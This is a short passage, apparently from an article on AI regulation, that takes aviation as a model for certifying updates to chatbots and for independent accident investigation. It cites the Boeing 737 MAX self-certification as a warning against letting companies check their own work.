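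**Aviation** is most useful as a model for handling updates and accidents. A manufacturer that wants to make a major change to an approved aircraft needs approval only for the change, an approach that would suit chatbots that their developers keep adjusting. Independent investigators also study crashes and near misses and publish their findings. Aviation has a numerical target, under which a failure that would destroy a large airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but engineers reach it with the kind of component data that AI lacks. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company check its own work. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.
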